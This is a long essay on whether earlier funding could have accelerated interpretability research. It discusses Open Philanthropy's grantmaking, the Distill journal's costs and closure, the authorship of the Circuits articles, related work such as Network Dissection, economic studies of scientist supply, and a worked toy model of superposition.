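Suppose a researcher wanted one picture for each of its 10,000 or so neurons, with the 2,560 rounds of optimization that *Feature Visualization* used:

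10,000 × 2,560 = 25.6 million rounds

If a graphics processor (GPU) completes 50 rounds a second, this takes 512,000 seconds, or about six days. Renting the GPU at $2 an hour would cost about $285. The speed and the rent are both assumptions, but even if together they made this estimate ten times too low, the complete set would cost less than $3,000.

Labor was by far the larger expense. At the middle estimate, a thousand hours of a researcher's time cost about $250,000, and Olah's team spent thousands of hours looking at neurons.

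Studying a finished network also avoids the cost of training it. Google had already paid to train InceptionV1, and the researchers' notebooks were free. A university group with two or three GPUs could have done much of the work in the Circuits thread, and a biologist with no GPU could at least have started it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents the field as attractive to neuroscientists partly because experiments would be much easier to run than in their old field. A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, change any connection, and run the same input again.

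Large language models would have been harder for outside researchers to study. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, more than any single GPU of the time could hold. A grant could have bought more hardware, but the companies that trained such models often kept the weights private, so outsiders also needed permission. Smaller language models were available, however, and a funder could have used those to start research on transformers in 2019.

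### Whether anyone went without

The most direct statement that money was available is Hubinger's secondhand report that scientists who switched to interpretability could get funding. It describes 2019, when Open Philanthropy had already been funding AI safety for four years, and is weak evidence about 2015 or 2016. Hubinger doesn't name a funder, or a scientist who switched and got funding.

Still, the claim is plausible. The foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million after expressing serious doubts about its research, so it was not demanding certainty. If Olah, or somebody he vouched for, had applied in 2018 with a plan for a small independent laboratory, the foundation seems very unlikely to have refused because of the cost.

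But MIRI already had staff, a research agenda, and people who had argued for its approach for years. Interpretability had no such organization outside the companies to make its case. The people best placed to found one already had good jobs at Google and OpenAI that let them do the research they wanted. So there may have been plenty of money for an independent laboratory but nobody with a reason to ask for it.

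The absence of known rejected proposals is weak evidence that nothing went unfunded. Foundations seldom publish the applications they decline, and many people would never have applied. A doctoral student in 2016 who liked the pictures from DeepDream, but knew that hiring committees counted conference papers, could have chosen another subject, and no funder would have a record of it.

A funder can find such people by announcing that it wants to pay for a particular kind of work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it preferred to build the field in general. By November 2021 it had requested proposals on interpretability, but most of the Circuits articles were already out by then. There were other small encouragements, such as the Distill Prize for clear explanations of machine learning, but a prize rewards work people have already managed to do.

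There is little sign that funders rejected good applications for interpretability research before 2020. It is quite possible that some people would have applied if funders had publicly offered several years' salary. I think that is more likely than unreported rejections of good proposals.

### Why the funders spent slowly

Open Philanthropy's explanation at the time was that it had to learn the subject first. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the faster the foundation got up to speed, the faster it could prepare for informed giving. Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of its grants in this area, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that AI was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

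The staff took longer to decide which grants to recommend than to get them approved. Berger recalls that in the very early days, approving a grant meant sending an email to Cari Tuna, who provides most of the foundation's money together with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz.

Berger has since given two accounts of what held the foundation back. The first is in his review of 2024. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year, but he judged that it had moved too slowly and should have expanded its support earlier. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of past grants. On the second point, he conceded that the foundation had been slow to notice that AI progress was making technical research more worthwhile.

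This is an admission of error, and critics can fairly quote it. But it mostly concerns the years just before 2025, when there were far more capable models to study and far more people trained to study them, so it doesn't show that the foundation should have spent $50 million in 2017. If anything, the disappointing results from the early grants suggest that more grants of the same kind would have disappointed too. Those results are little evidence of how grants for interpretability would have done, because the foundation had not made interpretability a priority.

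In the second account, from the letter published in March 2026, Berger writes that "a lack of talent and strategic clarity" limited what the foundation could do at first. Because the field was so small, the foundation mainly paid for training programs and new research centers, and let them explore. By early 2025, he adds, the main bottleneck was no longer a lack of useful research paradigms but shortages of funding and talent.

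A funder has a motive to say that money was never the problem in the years when it gave little. Berger's explanation is more believable because he says funding did become a problem later, when his foundation was again the main source of it. He is also recalling years that he mostly spent in charge of other programs, and by his own account he was at first skeptical that the work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

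Coefficient Giving's recent grantmaking is another reason to be cautious about staff shortages as an explanation. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after it published a detailed list of the research it wanted and simplified its approval process. In 2026 it agreed to give $10 million to a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after their first conversation. The foundation still describes staff time as its main limit. But some of that limit evidently came from how it chose to work, and a foundation willing to decide faster could have offered more in 2017 as well, though it would have had much less to choose from.

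People also disagreed about what kind of research deserved support. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, four people thought the field had done too much theory and too few experiments. Hubinger defended the theorists, saying that when they did much of their work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that empirical research had looked "way less good three, four years ago."

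His defense fits research that needed a model able to plan, deceive or follow instructions. It fits interpretability less well, because Olah's group needed a model with neurons they could understand, even if it wasn't highly capable, and Google had trained one in 2014.

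## Could money have kept Distill going?

Distill, the online journal that published the main articles on InceptionV1, stopped accepting papers in July 2021. The volunteers who ran it wrote two candid accounts of their difficulties. A grant that was small by the standards of the time could have paid for all their editing, and salaried editors would probably have kept the journal open longer. But by 2021 the editors had stopped believing in the idea behind it, and more money wouldn't have changed that.

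### Academic credit for explanations

Olah and Carter founded Distill to win academic credit for work that rarely got any. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah says that publishing explanations, visualizations and interactive articles in an academic journal was meant to make universities count them as real contributions, so that more people would produce them.

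Olah thinks the official approval that came with his Thiel Fellowship mattered more than the money. The adults around him had opposed his plans, but they changed their minds once somebody had backed them.

Distill adopted the outward features of a journal, such as peer review, a listing in Google Scholar and a permanent identifier for each article. It rejected work already formally published elsewhere in much the same form, because the editors didn't want readers to see Distill articles as blog posts accompanying the real papers.

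In an August editorial update, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. It had published only 12 papers. The editors had considered lowering their standards but decided against it because they thought a few outstanding examples would do more to make this kind of work respectable.

### The editors' workload

Most researchers who wrote for Distill lacked some of the skills it demanded, especially in design, so the editors helped with diagrams, prose and the structure of the argument. In 2018 they estimated that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article. They did it without pay, on top of their research jobs, and some authors waited a long time for a decision.

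The editor who had spent those hours helping an author often also had to decide whether to publish the article. The 2018 update calls these "paralyzing dual roles."

The editors tried to fix both problems that year. According to Distill's page for authors, they ended their mentoring policy, considered only complete articles, and set a procedure for bringing in an outside editor when one of them had a conflict of interest. They also planned to enlarge the team, starting with Arvind Satyanarayan, who had written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with Olah.

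When Distill announced its hiatus, its editors wrote that several volunteers had burned out (Distill, 2021). They had cut back on mentoring, but every article still needed a lot of work, and reviews had become slower. They blamed the burnout partly on standards they could not meet and partly on conflicting goals, since they had to reject people they had mentored and wanted to publish their own articles while running an independent journal.

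Outsiders had noticed this second conflict years before. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted 26 authors' names on Distill's articles. Google employees accounted for 21 of them, and people who were or later became editors accounted for 12. Anderson was tempted to dismiss the journal as a corporate vanity project. He advised the editors to separate it from Google and to add an editorial board and a layer of management.

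His count was fairly accurate and the criticism hurt, but few people wrote articles of this kind, and most of them knew one another. The editors, who were among the people best able to write such articles, responded to this kind of criticism by not publishing several of their own, even though they thought readers would have valued them.

### The founding idea

The burnout might have been a reason to find new editors, but the hiatus notice gives a more basic reason for stopping: the editors no longer believed their theory of how Distill would do good.

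Distill's editors had expected journal publication to change how universities treated unusual work. They came to think that open-minded institutions would judge a good article on its merits wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would find Distill too strange to count. Olah says in the interview that only a small group of institutions fell in between. One university had encouraged him to apply for a professorship even though he has no degree.

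The editors also came to think they had been wrong about why so few people wrote such articles. They now believed the main obstacle was the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill required. Olah estimates that such an article takes about five times as much effort as a typical paper. If it earns the same credit, a researcher who cares about credit will write papers instead. The people who wrote for Distill mostly did so because they loved the work.

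This diagnosis is the impression of the people who knew the journal best, and they give no figures on hiring or promotion to support it. They also had salaries from Google, OpenAI or other employers, so they were badly placed to notice people who would have written or edited for Distill if it had paid them.

### The cost of paid editing

The 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of what the volunteers' help was worth. Twelve articles at 20 to 80 hours each come to

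12 × 20 = 240 hours, or 12 × 80 = 960 hours

The table prices these hours at $100 each, an assumed rate for a skilled freelance editor, and at $250 each, the hourly cost of a researcher under the middle estimate for Olah's team.

| Mentoring per article | Hours for 12 articles | At $100 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 240 | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| 80 hours | 960 | $96,000 | $240,000 |

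Even 960 hours is only about half a year's work for one person, and the editors spread it over nearly two years.

The sum leaves out the time editors spent helping with papers they later rejected, finding and chasing reviewers, managing the journal, and building the software that displayed the articles. Authors probably spent more time on their articles than editors spent mentoring them. Distill warned authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate, or more than 1,200 hours for 12 such articles.

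A permanent staff would therefore be more realistic to price. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, a later look at why the journal ended, Oderinwale (2025) observes that each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a specialist in the subject. At $150,000 each, the three would have cost $450,000 a year, or about $2 million between the launch in March 2017 and the hiatus. If the specialist had instead cost $500,000 a year, as assumed for Olah's team, the total would have been about $3.5 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised MIRI slightly more than that over three years.

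So at least one funder could have provided the money. The editors could have asked several others, since they had just persuaded some rich and well-connected people to pay for a prize.

### The Distill Prize

The prize was for clear explanations of machine learning, whether or not they had appeared in Distill. Its endowment was $125,000, more than it would have cost to mentor all 12 articles at $100 an hour. Olah, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google contributed. On the prize's page, Distill promised awards of $10,000 each, every year from 2018, with decisions by the end of February.

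Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 and agreed to handle the administration. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* gives its estimate of what would have happened without its money:

- a 60% chance that the prize would run equally well,
- a 30% chance that it would run less well, and
- a 10% chance that it would not go ahead at all.

The foundation hoped the prize would encourage researchers to understand their systems more deeply, and would introduce the foundation to people who could think clearly about AI risk. It thought better explanations might also improve interpretability over time, but this was "not a major consideration."

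These are honest odds for a grant that probably made little difference. They also show that the foundation worried about whether the prize would have enough money and administrative help. The prize got both, and the judges still could not choose a winner on time. By August 2018 they had 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and no good way of comparing these with articles. The editors admitted to perfectionism and hoped to make an award by Thanksgiving.

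There is no public sign that anyone won the prize. Its page lists no winner and still describes the awards as upcoming.

Paying judges might have helped with this, but more prize money would not have. If each of the 59 submissions took five hours to read or watch, going through them all once would take 295 hours and cost $29,500 at $100 an hour. The donors funded the prize, but volunteers who were already overloaded had to choose the winners.

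A prize was also a poor way to pay authors. At $100 an hour, $10,000 covers the 100 hours of work that Distill told them to expect. But authors could not count on winning, and working unpaid was a bigger risk for those who needed the money most.

### Salaried editors

The best case for paying editors comes from a smaller project. *Launching the Parametric Press* (Conlen and Hohman, 2019) describes an online magazine of interactive articles about science and society. The organizers asked for ideas instead of finished articles, received 34, and accepted seven. They then supplied design, programming and editing as a group. After about three months of work, they published six articles, half as many as Distill had published by August 2018. Each author received between $500 and $1,000. One author was a particle physicist at CERN, and some had never written code.

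Conlen and Hohman agreed with Distill's editors that few people have all the necessary skills, so they divided the work and joined projects early. Distill's editors complained that their advice often came too late, after an author had settled an article's foundations. With a paid designer and a programmer, Distill could have joined projects at the start. It lacked the time to do so, and in 2018 it began judging only complete articles.

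The comparison has limits. One of the magazine's best-known articles explained something people already understood, how the JPEG image format works. Distill's articles on neural networks often reported new research, and someone had to find a circuit before a designer could draw it. The fees were also a small part of the magazine's true cost, since Hohman, for example, was living on a NASA research fellowship.

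Money could also have bought better tools. In his doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen attributes the effort interactive articles require to complex general-purpose programming tools and a lack of design guidance. Oderinwale recommends reusable templates and visualizations, and suggests grants as one way to support explanatory work. Distill already gave its template away, and its articles still took a lot of work, so better software would probably have saved some time, but authors would still have had to do most of the thinking.

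Salaries would have done less to resolve the conflict between helping authors and judging them. A larger staff could have divided the two jobs, but Distill had been able to call in outside editors for years and still found the arrangement awkward. An editor who spends 50 hours on an article is almost a co-author. If the article then credits the editor, critics see Distill publishing its own people again, and paying the editor would make that look worse.

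New staff would also have been hard to find quickly. Olah says he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. No university course taught that combination. Distill found some of its editors by inviting people who had already written for it, so hiring them would have meant more articles by staff. A funder who started paying for training in 2017 might have had a few more candidates by 2019 or 2020.

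By 2021, even a full set of salaries might not have saved the journal. The editors had considered handing it over, but preferred to preserve it as it was rather than dilute its character. They also worried that its existence discouraged other people from starting something better. Nearly four years later, Oderinwale still found no successor, although anyone could use the template. Perhaps no funder was interested, or nobody with the skills wanted the job. The editors may also have been right that authors could manage without a journal.

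For interpretability, Distill's closure mattered less than the time already spent on running it. The Circuits thread ran until April 2021, so the hiatus delayed none of it. But Olah was editing other people's articles while he was trying to understand InceptionV1. If he did half the mentoring, it took him 480 hours on the high estimate, or 12 working weeks over two years. He did this on top of his job, so paid help would have freed only some of that time for research. It might have brought his results forward by weeks, or perhaps a couple of months if he also did much of the unpaid management.

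Anthropic's interpretability researchers still publish interactive articles in the style of Distill. They post them on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they explain that they would previously have submitted them to the journal. Anthropic pays them to do the research and to explain it, and nobody has to decide whether to accept a colleague's paper.

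## Was the shortage one of people?

Between November 2017 and April 2021, Distill published 15 articles on feature visualization and circuits, and Chris Olah was an author of all of them. If the work depended that much on him, more money could have sped it up only by paying for people to help him or for training others to lead it.

### Who wrote the articles

The 15 articles have 17 authors between them, according to ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications. This count excludes the page that introduces the Circuits thread, which isn't a separate piece of research.

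| Author | Articles, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Chris Olah | 15 |
| Ludwig Schubert | 14 |
| Nick Cammarata | 11 |
| Gabriel Goh | 11 |
| Shan Carter | 8 |
| Michael Petrov | 7 |
| Chelsea Voss | 7 |
| Alexander Mordvintsev | 3 |
| Ian Johnson | 2 |
| Eight others | 1 each |

Nine people wrote more than one article, and the seven with the most credits account for 73 of the 86 author credits. Any list of Olah's publications will name him on every article, but Distill's index contains no other article on either subject. Outsiders published there on related questions. For example, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee examined a method for estimating which parts of an input led to a decision.

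The count has obvious weaknesses. Olah had helped found the journal, and the head of a team is often listed as an author on everything the team writes. The count also doesn't measure how many people would have joined if somebody had paid them. Google and OpenAI employed most of the people who did this work, and Olah worked at one and then the other, so an article without him was unlikely to appear, however many capable people there were elsewhere.

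Nine people wrote the four articles of 2017 to 2019, and eleven people wrote the eleven articles of 2020 and 2021. Only Olah, Schubert and Carter were in both groups. Cammarata, Goh, Petrov and Voss first appear in 2020, and each had been first author of at least one article by spring 2021. Other people could evidently learn to do this research, at least if they worked with someone who already knew how.

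### Pictures from other laboratories

Researchers outside Olah's group also made pictures of what neurons respond to. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune worked on the problem at the University of Wyoming and elsewhere. Their 2019 survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compares pictures from seven methods and credits several laboratories with the penalties, blurs and random shifts that suppress noise.

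Their own best-known method used a second network to keep the pictures realistic. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator, a network trained to turn a short code into something like a photograph. They then searched for the code *y* that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image that the generator produces from the code y, a is the activation of the chosen neuron on that image, and the last term discourages extreme codes. The generator can produce only certain kinds of image, so the search rarely ends in noise. The results looked much more like photographs than earlier pictures. Quality fell when the researchers applied the method to networks, such as InceptionV1, that were unlike the one they had used to train the generator.

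The same group also noticed that one picture can give too narrow an idea of a neuron. For *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), they sorted training images into clusters and started a separate search from the average image of each cluster. That was 21 months before Olah's group published a method for producing varied pictures of one neuron.

Without Olah, then, researchers would still have had good pictures of neurons by 2017, although perhaps not such clear explanations or such convenient software.

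### Network Dissection

A group at MIT went further in one respect and measured what neurons detect. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, described a procedure that any laboratory could apply to a convolutional network:

1. Combine several collections of labeled images into one. Theirs, called Broden, covered 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. For most of these, people had marked the exact pixels that show the concept.
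2. Run the images through the network and find the level that a neuron's activation exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Mark the regions of each image where the neuron exceeds that level.
4. Compare these regions with the labeled regions for every concept.
5. Give the neuron the label of the concept that fits best, provided the fit is good enough.

The measure of fit is intersection over union:

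IoU = (area where the neuron fires and the concept is present) ÷ (area where either is true)

Both areas are totals across the images. A perfect detector would score 1, but Bau and colleagues accepted any score above 0.04, which is a low threshold. They say that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

"Network Dissection" also checked its labels with human raters, who looked at 15 highlighted images for each neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns, and the method would probably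 have missed many of the curve detectors for the same reason.

Their most important experiment tested whether single neurons are more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that they were not. If that was right, there would be little reason to study neurons one at a time.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 activations in that last layer, f(x), and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each entry of Qf(x) is a mixture of the original neurons. The rest of the network can undo the rotation and produce exactly the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a single entry fell by 80%.

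This is good evidence that training had lined up many concepts with individual neurons, though it comes from one layer of one network and covers only concepts in Broden. Still, the MIT group published it seven months before *Feature Visualization*, which compared neurons with random directions much less systematically.

They also ranked four network designs by how many different concepts each one's last convolutional layer detected. InceptionV1 came third, behind a residual network and VGG and ahead of AlexNet. The comparison may favor wide layers, since tripling the neurons in AlexNet's last layer produced many more detectors. Still, the ranking, which a funder could have read in 2017, is some evidence against the impression that InceptionV1 was uniquely understandable.

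### What the other groups left undone

These laboratories had money. The MIT group thanked the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Toyota, Google and Amazon for funding. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also acknowledges an explainable AI program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a Facebook fellowship for Bolei Zhou. Clune had a National Science Foundation award for his part of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, and Yosinski had a NASA fellowship. None of this money came from donors worried about AI risk. Acknowledgments don't show which applications failed or what else the researchers wanted to do, but ordinary funders were clearly willing to pay people to study neurons.

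Conferences accepted some of this work too. Nguyen's paper on generators appeared in 2016 at what is now called NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Carter and Olah's complaint about academic credit therefore applies better to explanations and slow descriptive work than to interpretability as a whole. Unlike a 50-page description of ten curve detectors, a new method or a measurement that ranks networks looks like a normal machine learning paper.

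The published work of these groups mostly studied neurons rather than the weights between them. In his 2020 slides, Olah said that interpretability research generally does not aim to reverse-engineer networks. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone willing to put in enough effort could really understand a neural network, and called this "a big bet that I'm making, that most other people aren't making." Even people worried about AI risk mostly disagreed with him. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists his belief that very strong interpretability is possible at all as one of his biggest differences from them.

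So the shortage was of people willing to spend thousands of hours studying the inside of a single network. Larger unconditional grants to the existing laboratories would probably have paid for more pictures and measurements.

### How much a field depends on its leader

Economists have estimated what other scientists lose when a leading one dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They followed the stars' co-authors on American medical school faculties, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and co-author. They compared each co-author with a scientist whose star had lived, matched on career age and on output before the death.

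The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. The deaths were unexpected, so the fall probably wasn't caused by people leaving a star whose work was already declining. Output fell more for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, but not for those whose star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star's ideas mattered more than their influence over funding.

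The percentage sounds small, but each star had 47 such collaborators on average:

47 × 5% ≈ 2.4, and 47 × 8% ≈ 3.8

After a star died, the collaborators' combined output fell by the amount two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the loss of the star's own future work.

The same percentages applied to a field of a dozen people come to less than one person's work. That estimate must be too low for Olah. The collaborators in the study were professors with their own laboratories and topics, and the researchers deliberately left out the effect on students and postdoctoral trainees. Many of Olah's co-authors were members of his own team, following a program he had chosen. If he had left the subject in 2018, a good part of that program might have ended.

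The work might also have restarted somewhere else. An early version of the study, quoted by MIT News, suggested that when one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another might slowly expand to take its place. Zhou and Bau could plausibly have taken up the work, since they already had a way to find the neurons worth studying. But if the replacement was slow, it might not have come before 2020.

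A funder in 2016 also had to consider what a second leader would add. Interpretability was not a crowded field, so a second leader was less likely to repeat what the first was about to do. Even in 2020, nobody understood most of InceptionV1's neurons well, and very few people were studying any other network in similar detail.

### From a grant to a researcher

A funder can hire people who already have the skills or pay for others to acquire them. The times below are rough estimates.

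| Route | Time to first results | Needed besides money |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an experienced interpretability researcher | Under a year | Someone willing to leave a good job |
| Retrain a scientist from another field | One to two years | A colleague who knows neural networks |
| Give a fellowship to a self-taught beginner | Three to five years | A way to judge people with no record |
| Pay for a doctoral place | Two to three years for a first paper, five or six for an independent researcher | A professor who works on the subject |

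The estimate for fellowships is based mainly on Olah's case. He took his $100,000 Thiel Fellowship in 2012. DeepDream appeared in 2015 and *Feature Visualization* in 2017. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his early attempts did not work very well. The fellowship gave him two years to work on whatever he liked, and he presented it to others as a break after which he could still return to university.

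One grant recipient valued the funder's approval more than the money, so a foundation could perhaps have achieved a lot with a small, well-publicized fellowship for people who wanted to study the inner workings of neural networks. Approval costs the funder almost nothing, but it has to come from an organization that the applicants' parents and professors respect.

Fellowships would not have worked for everyone. Olah says that almost everyone who writes to ask him whether to go to university should go, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. Many of the Thiel fellows who did well had already completed a large project of their own, and some had finished a degree before they were 20. Suppose one fellow in ten went on to lead research like Olah's, which is probably generous. At $100,000 per fellow, each leader would cost $1 million and emerge about five years after the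 grant. That is cheap, but fellowships that started in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began work on AI, would not have produced these leaders until around 2020.

Funding doctoral places would have been no faster. A student who started in 2016 could have published something in 2018 or 2019, but would have needed a supervisor who thought tracing weights was a sensible thesis topic.

Newcomers also need an experienced person's time. Olah divides research skill into taste, the ability to choose good problems, and technique. Taste develops slowly because a researcher may have to complete a project to discover that it was a bad choice. As a shortcut, he suggests that students list problems they think are important and have a mentor rate each from one to ten. For technique, he recommends programming side by side with someone good, since much of what that person knows is hard to teach any other way.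 In 2017, hardly anyone could mentor newcomers in this kind of work.

A simple model shows how this limits growth. Suppose that each experienced researcher trains two newcomers at a time, and that newcomers need two years before they can train others. The number of researchers then triples every two years:

N(t) = N₀ × 3^(t/2)

If each person trains two others every two years, one person in 2015 becomes 3 in 2017, 9 in 2019 and 27 in 2021. More money in 2019 could pay the nine better or buy them computers, but it couldn't shorten the two years of training. One more person able to train others in 2015 would double every later figure, while the same person arriving in 2019 would raise that year's figure from 9 to 10. The model is crude, since some people teach themselves and others leave.

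### Higher pay or more researchers

Some of the money spent on research goes to people who would have done the research anyway. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examines this using American survey data on the pay of scientific workers. Most research spending is salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when the government spends more, a significant part of the increase goes to higher wages. Goolsbee estimates that conventional figures for the effectiveness of such spending may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Private companies must also pay their own scientists more, so they do less research.

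The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If total spending S equals pay multiplied by the number of researchers N, then

N ∝ S^(ε/(1+ε))

With a supply elasticity of 0.25, doubling the budget raises the number of researchers by only 15% and their pay by 74%. With an elasticity of 4, it raises the number of researchers by 74% and their pay by 15%.

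Before 2020, the supply of people who had already shown they could lead interpretability research must have barely responded to money. When Olah moved from Google to OpenAI, Google lost the interpretability leader that OpenAI gained. A foundation that outbid both would have moved him again. Universities faced the same competition for researchers in neighboring groups, and by 2019 Yosinski and Clune both listed Uber's AI laboratory as an affiliation.

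However, Goolsbee's result is a poor guide to whether funding could have brought newcomers into interpretability. He studied the scientific workforce of a whole country, which grows slowly because universities take years to train people. A field of a dozen researchers can double by attracting 12 people from the rest of machine learning, and that would hardly have affected salaries there. A funder who wanted more people in interpretability needed to persuade researchers in nearby fields to switch.

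### The price of changing subject

In 2019, Olah proposed converting neuroscientists and systems biologists to interpretability research. He argued, in Hubinger's account, that their standards of evidence for studying circuits, their knowledge of recurring patterns and their research intuition might be just as helpful as expertise in machine learning. His team had already borrowed a standard experiment from neuroscientists who study animal vision, in which a researcher slowly rotates a curve and records a neuron's response.

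Economists' best estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject comes from biomedicine. The NIH runs competitions that set aside roughly $2 to 3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, based the estimate on scientists' decisions about whether to enter. Scientists have to adjust more for a competition far from their past work, so if they enter distant competitions only when the possible grant is larger, the extra money indicates how much they dislike changing direction.

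Scientists strongly dislike changing research direction. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a shift that is common in his data. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Money mattered much less than how close the topic was to the scientist's existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a topic match in the top percentile had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as one at the 80th percentile.

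Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years. Four years would have been long enough for a funder who wanted results before 2020, but one hoping to build a permanent field would have needed to keep paying or find people who would grow attached to the subject.

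At $4 million each, converting five biologists would have cost $20 million, two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Switching to neural networks would also be much more than a 30% change for most of them. But these estimates are for established scientists, most of whom have laboratories to run and staff to pay. A 28-year-old who has just finished a doctorate in computational neuroscience has far less to give up, and a small field can recruit the few who are already tempted to switch. Myers adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

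Olah's slides give some idea of how many people were interested. By mid-2020, the online discussion channel for circuits research had more than 300 members. About 20 were active, and about 10 researchers from several institutions were working on projects. The rest may have been only mildly curious, or their jobs may have left them no time. Offering a year's salary would have been a cheap way to find out, although the few experienced people could have supervised only a handful.

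If closeness to past work matters as much as Myers found, the most promising people to approach in 2017 were the researchers already studying neurons at MIT and in Clune's circle. They had the software and the networks, were used to examining individual units, and would only have had to move from labeling neurons to tracing the weights between them. A public offer of several years' funding for this work might have created a second circuits group by 2018. The researchers would have had reason to decline, though, because they already had funders and a line of research that conferences accepted.

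## Were the necessary ideas available before 2020?

A second circuits group in 2018 would soon have had the same problem as the first with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers later adopted sparse autoencoders for this problem, but the method became popular in interpretability only in 2023. Almost everything it needs existed by 2017, when a group at Carnegie Mellon University was already using a sparse autoencoder to separate the meanings of words.

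Olah's *Interpretability*, written for a request for proposals that Open Philanthropy published in 2021, gives an example of the confusion that polysemantic neurons cause. An auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the network is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the weight may only mean that cars have wheels.

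More staff could have explained more of InceptionV1, but a neuron without a single meaning stays confusing however long people look at it.

### Five features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. The network squeezes five features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five:

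h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the five features, and h is the pair of numbers in the middle. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each arrow. Training reduces the error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

When all five features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, as arrows at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

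The features are labeled A to E in order around the pentagon. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If each arrow has length 1, a feature at full strength adds the cosine of the angle between its arrow and another feature's arrow to that other feature's reading. This unwanted contribution, called interference, is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for the rest. Setting b to −0.31 removes the interference between neighbors, and the cutoff at zero removes the negative readings.

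| Features present | Reading | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before b and the cutoff | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A | After | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | Before b and the cutoff | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C | After | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network identifies the right feature, but its strength shrinks from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this shrinkage as a general drawback of suppressing interference. When A and C are both present, the network outputs a weak B, which isn't present, and misses both A and C.

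Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is absent 90% of the time, two or more of the five are present in only 8% of cases. If each is absent half the time, that rises to 81%, and the errors would far outweigh the benefit. The cutoff at zero also matters, since Elhage and colleagues found that a network without it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

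A real layer has hundreds of neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The layer could therefore hold far more features than neurons, with much less interference between any two features than in the pentagon.

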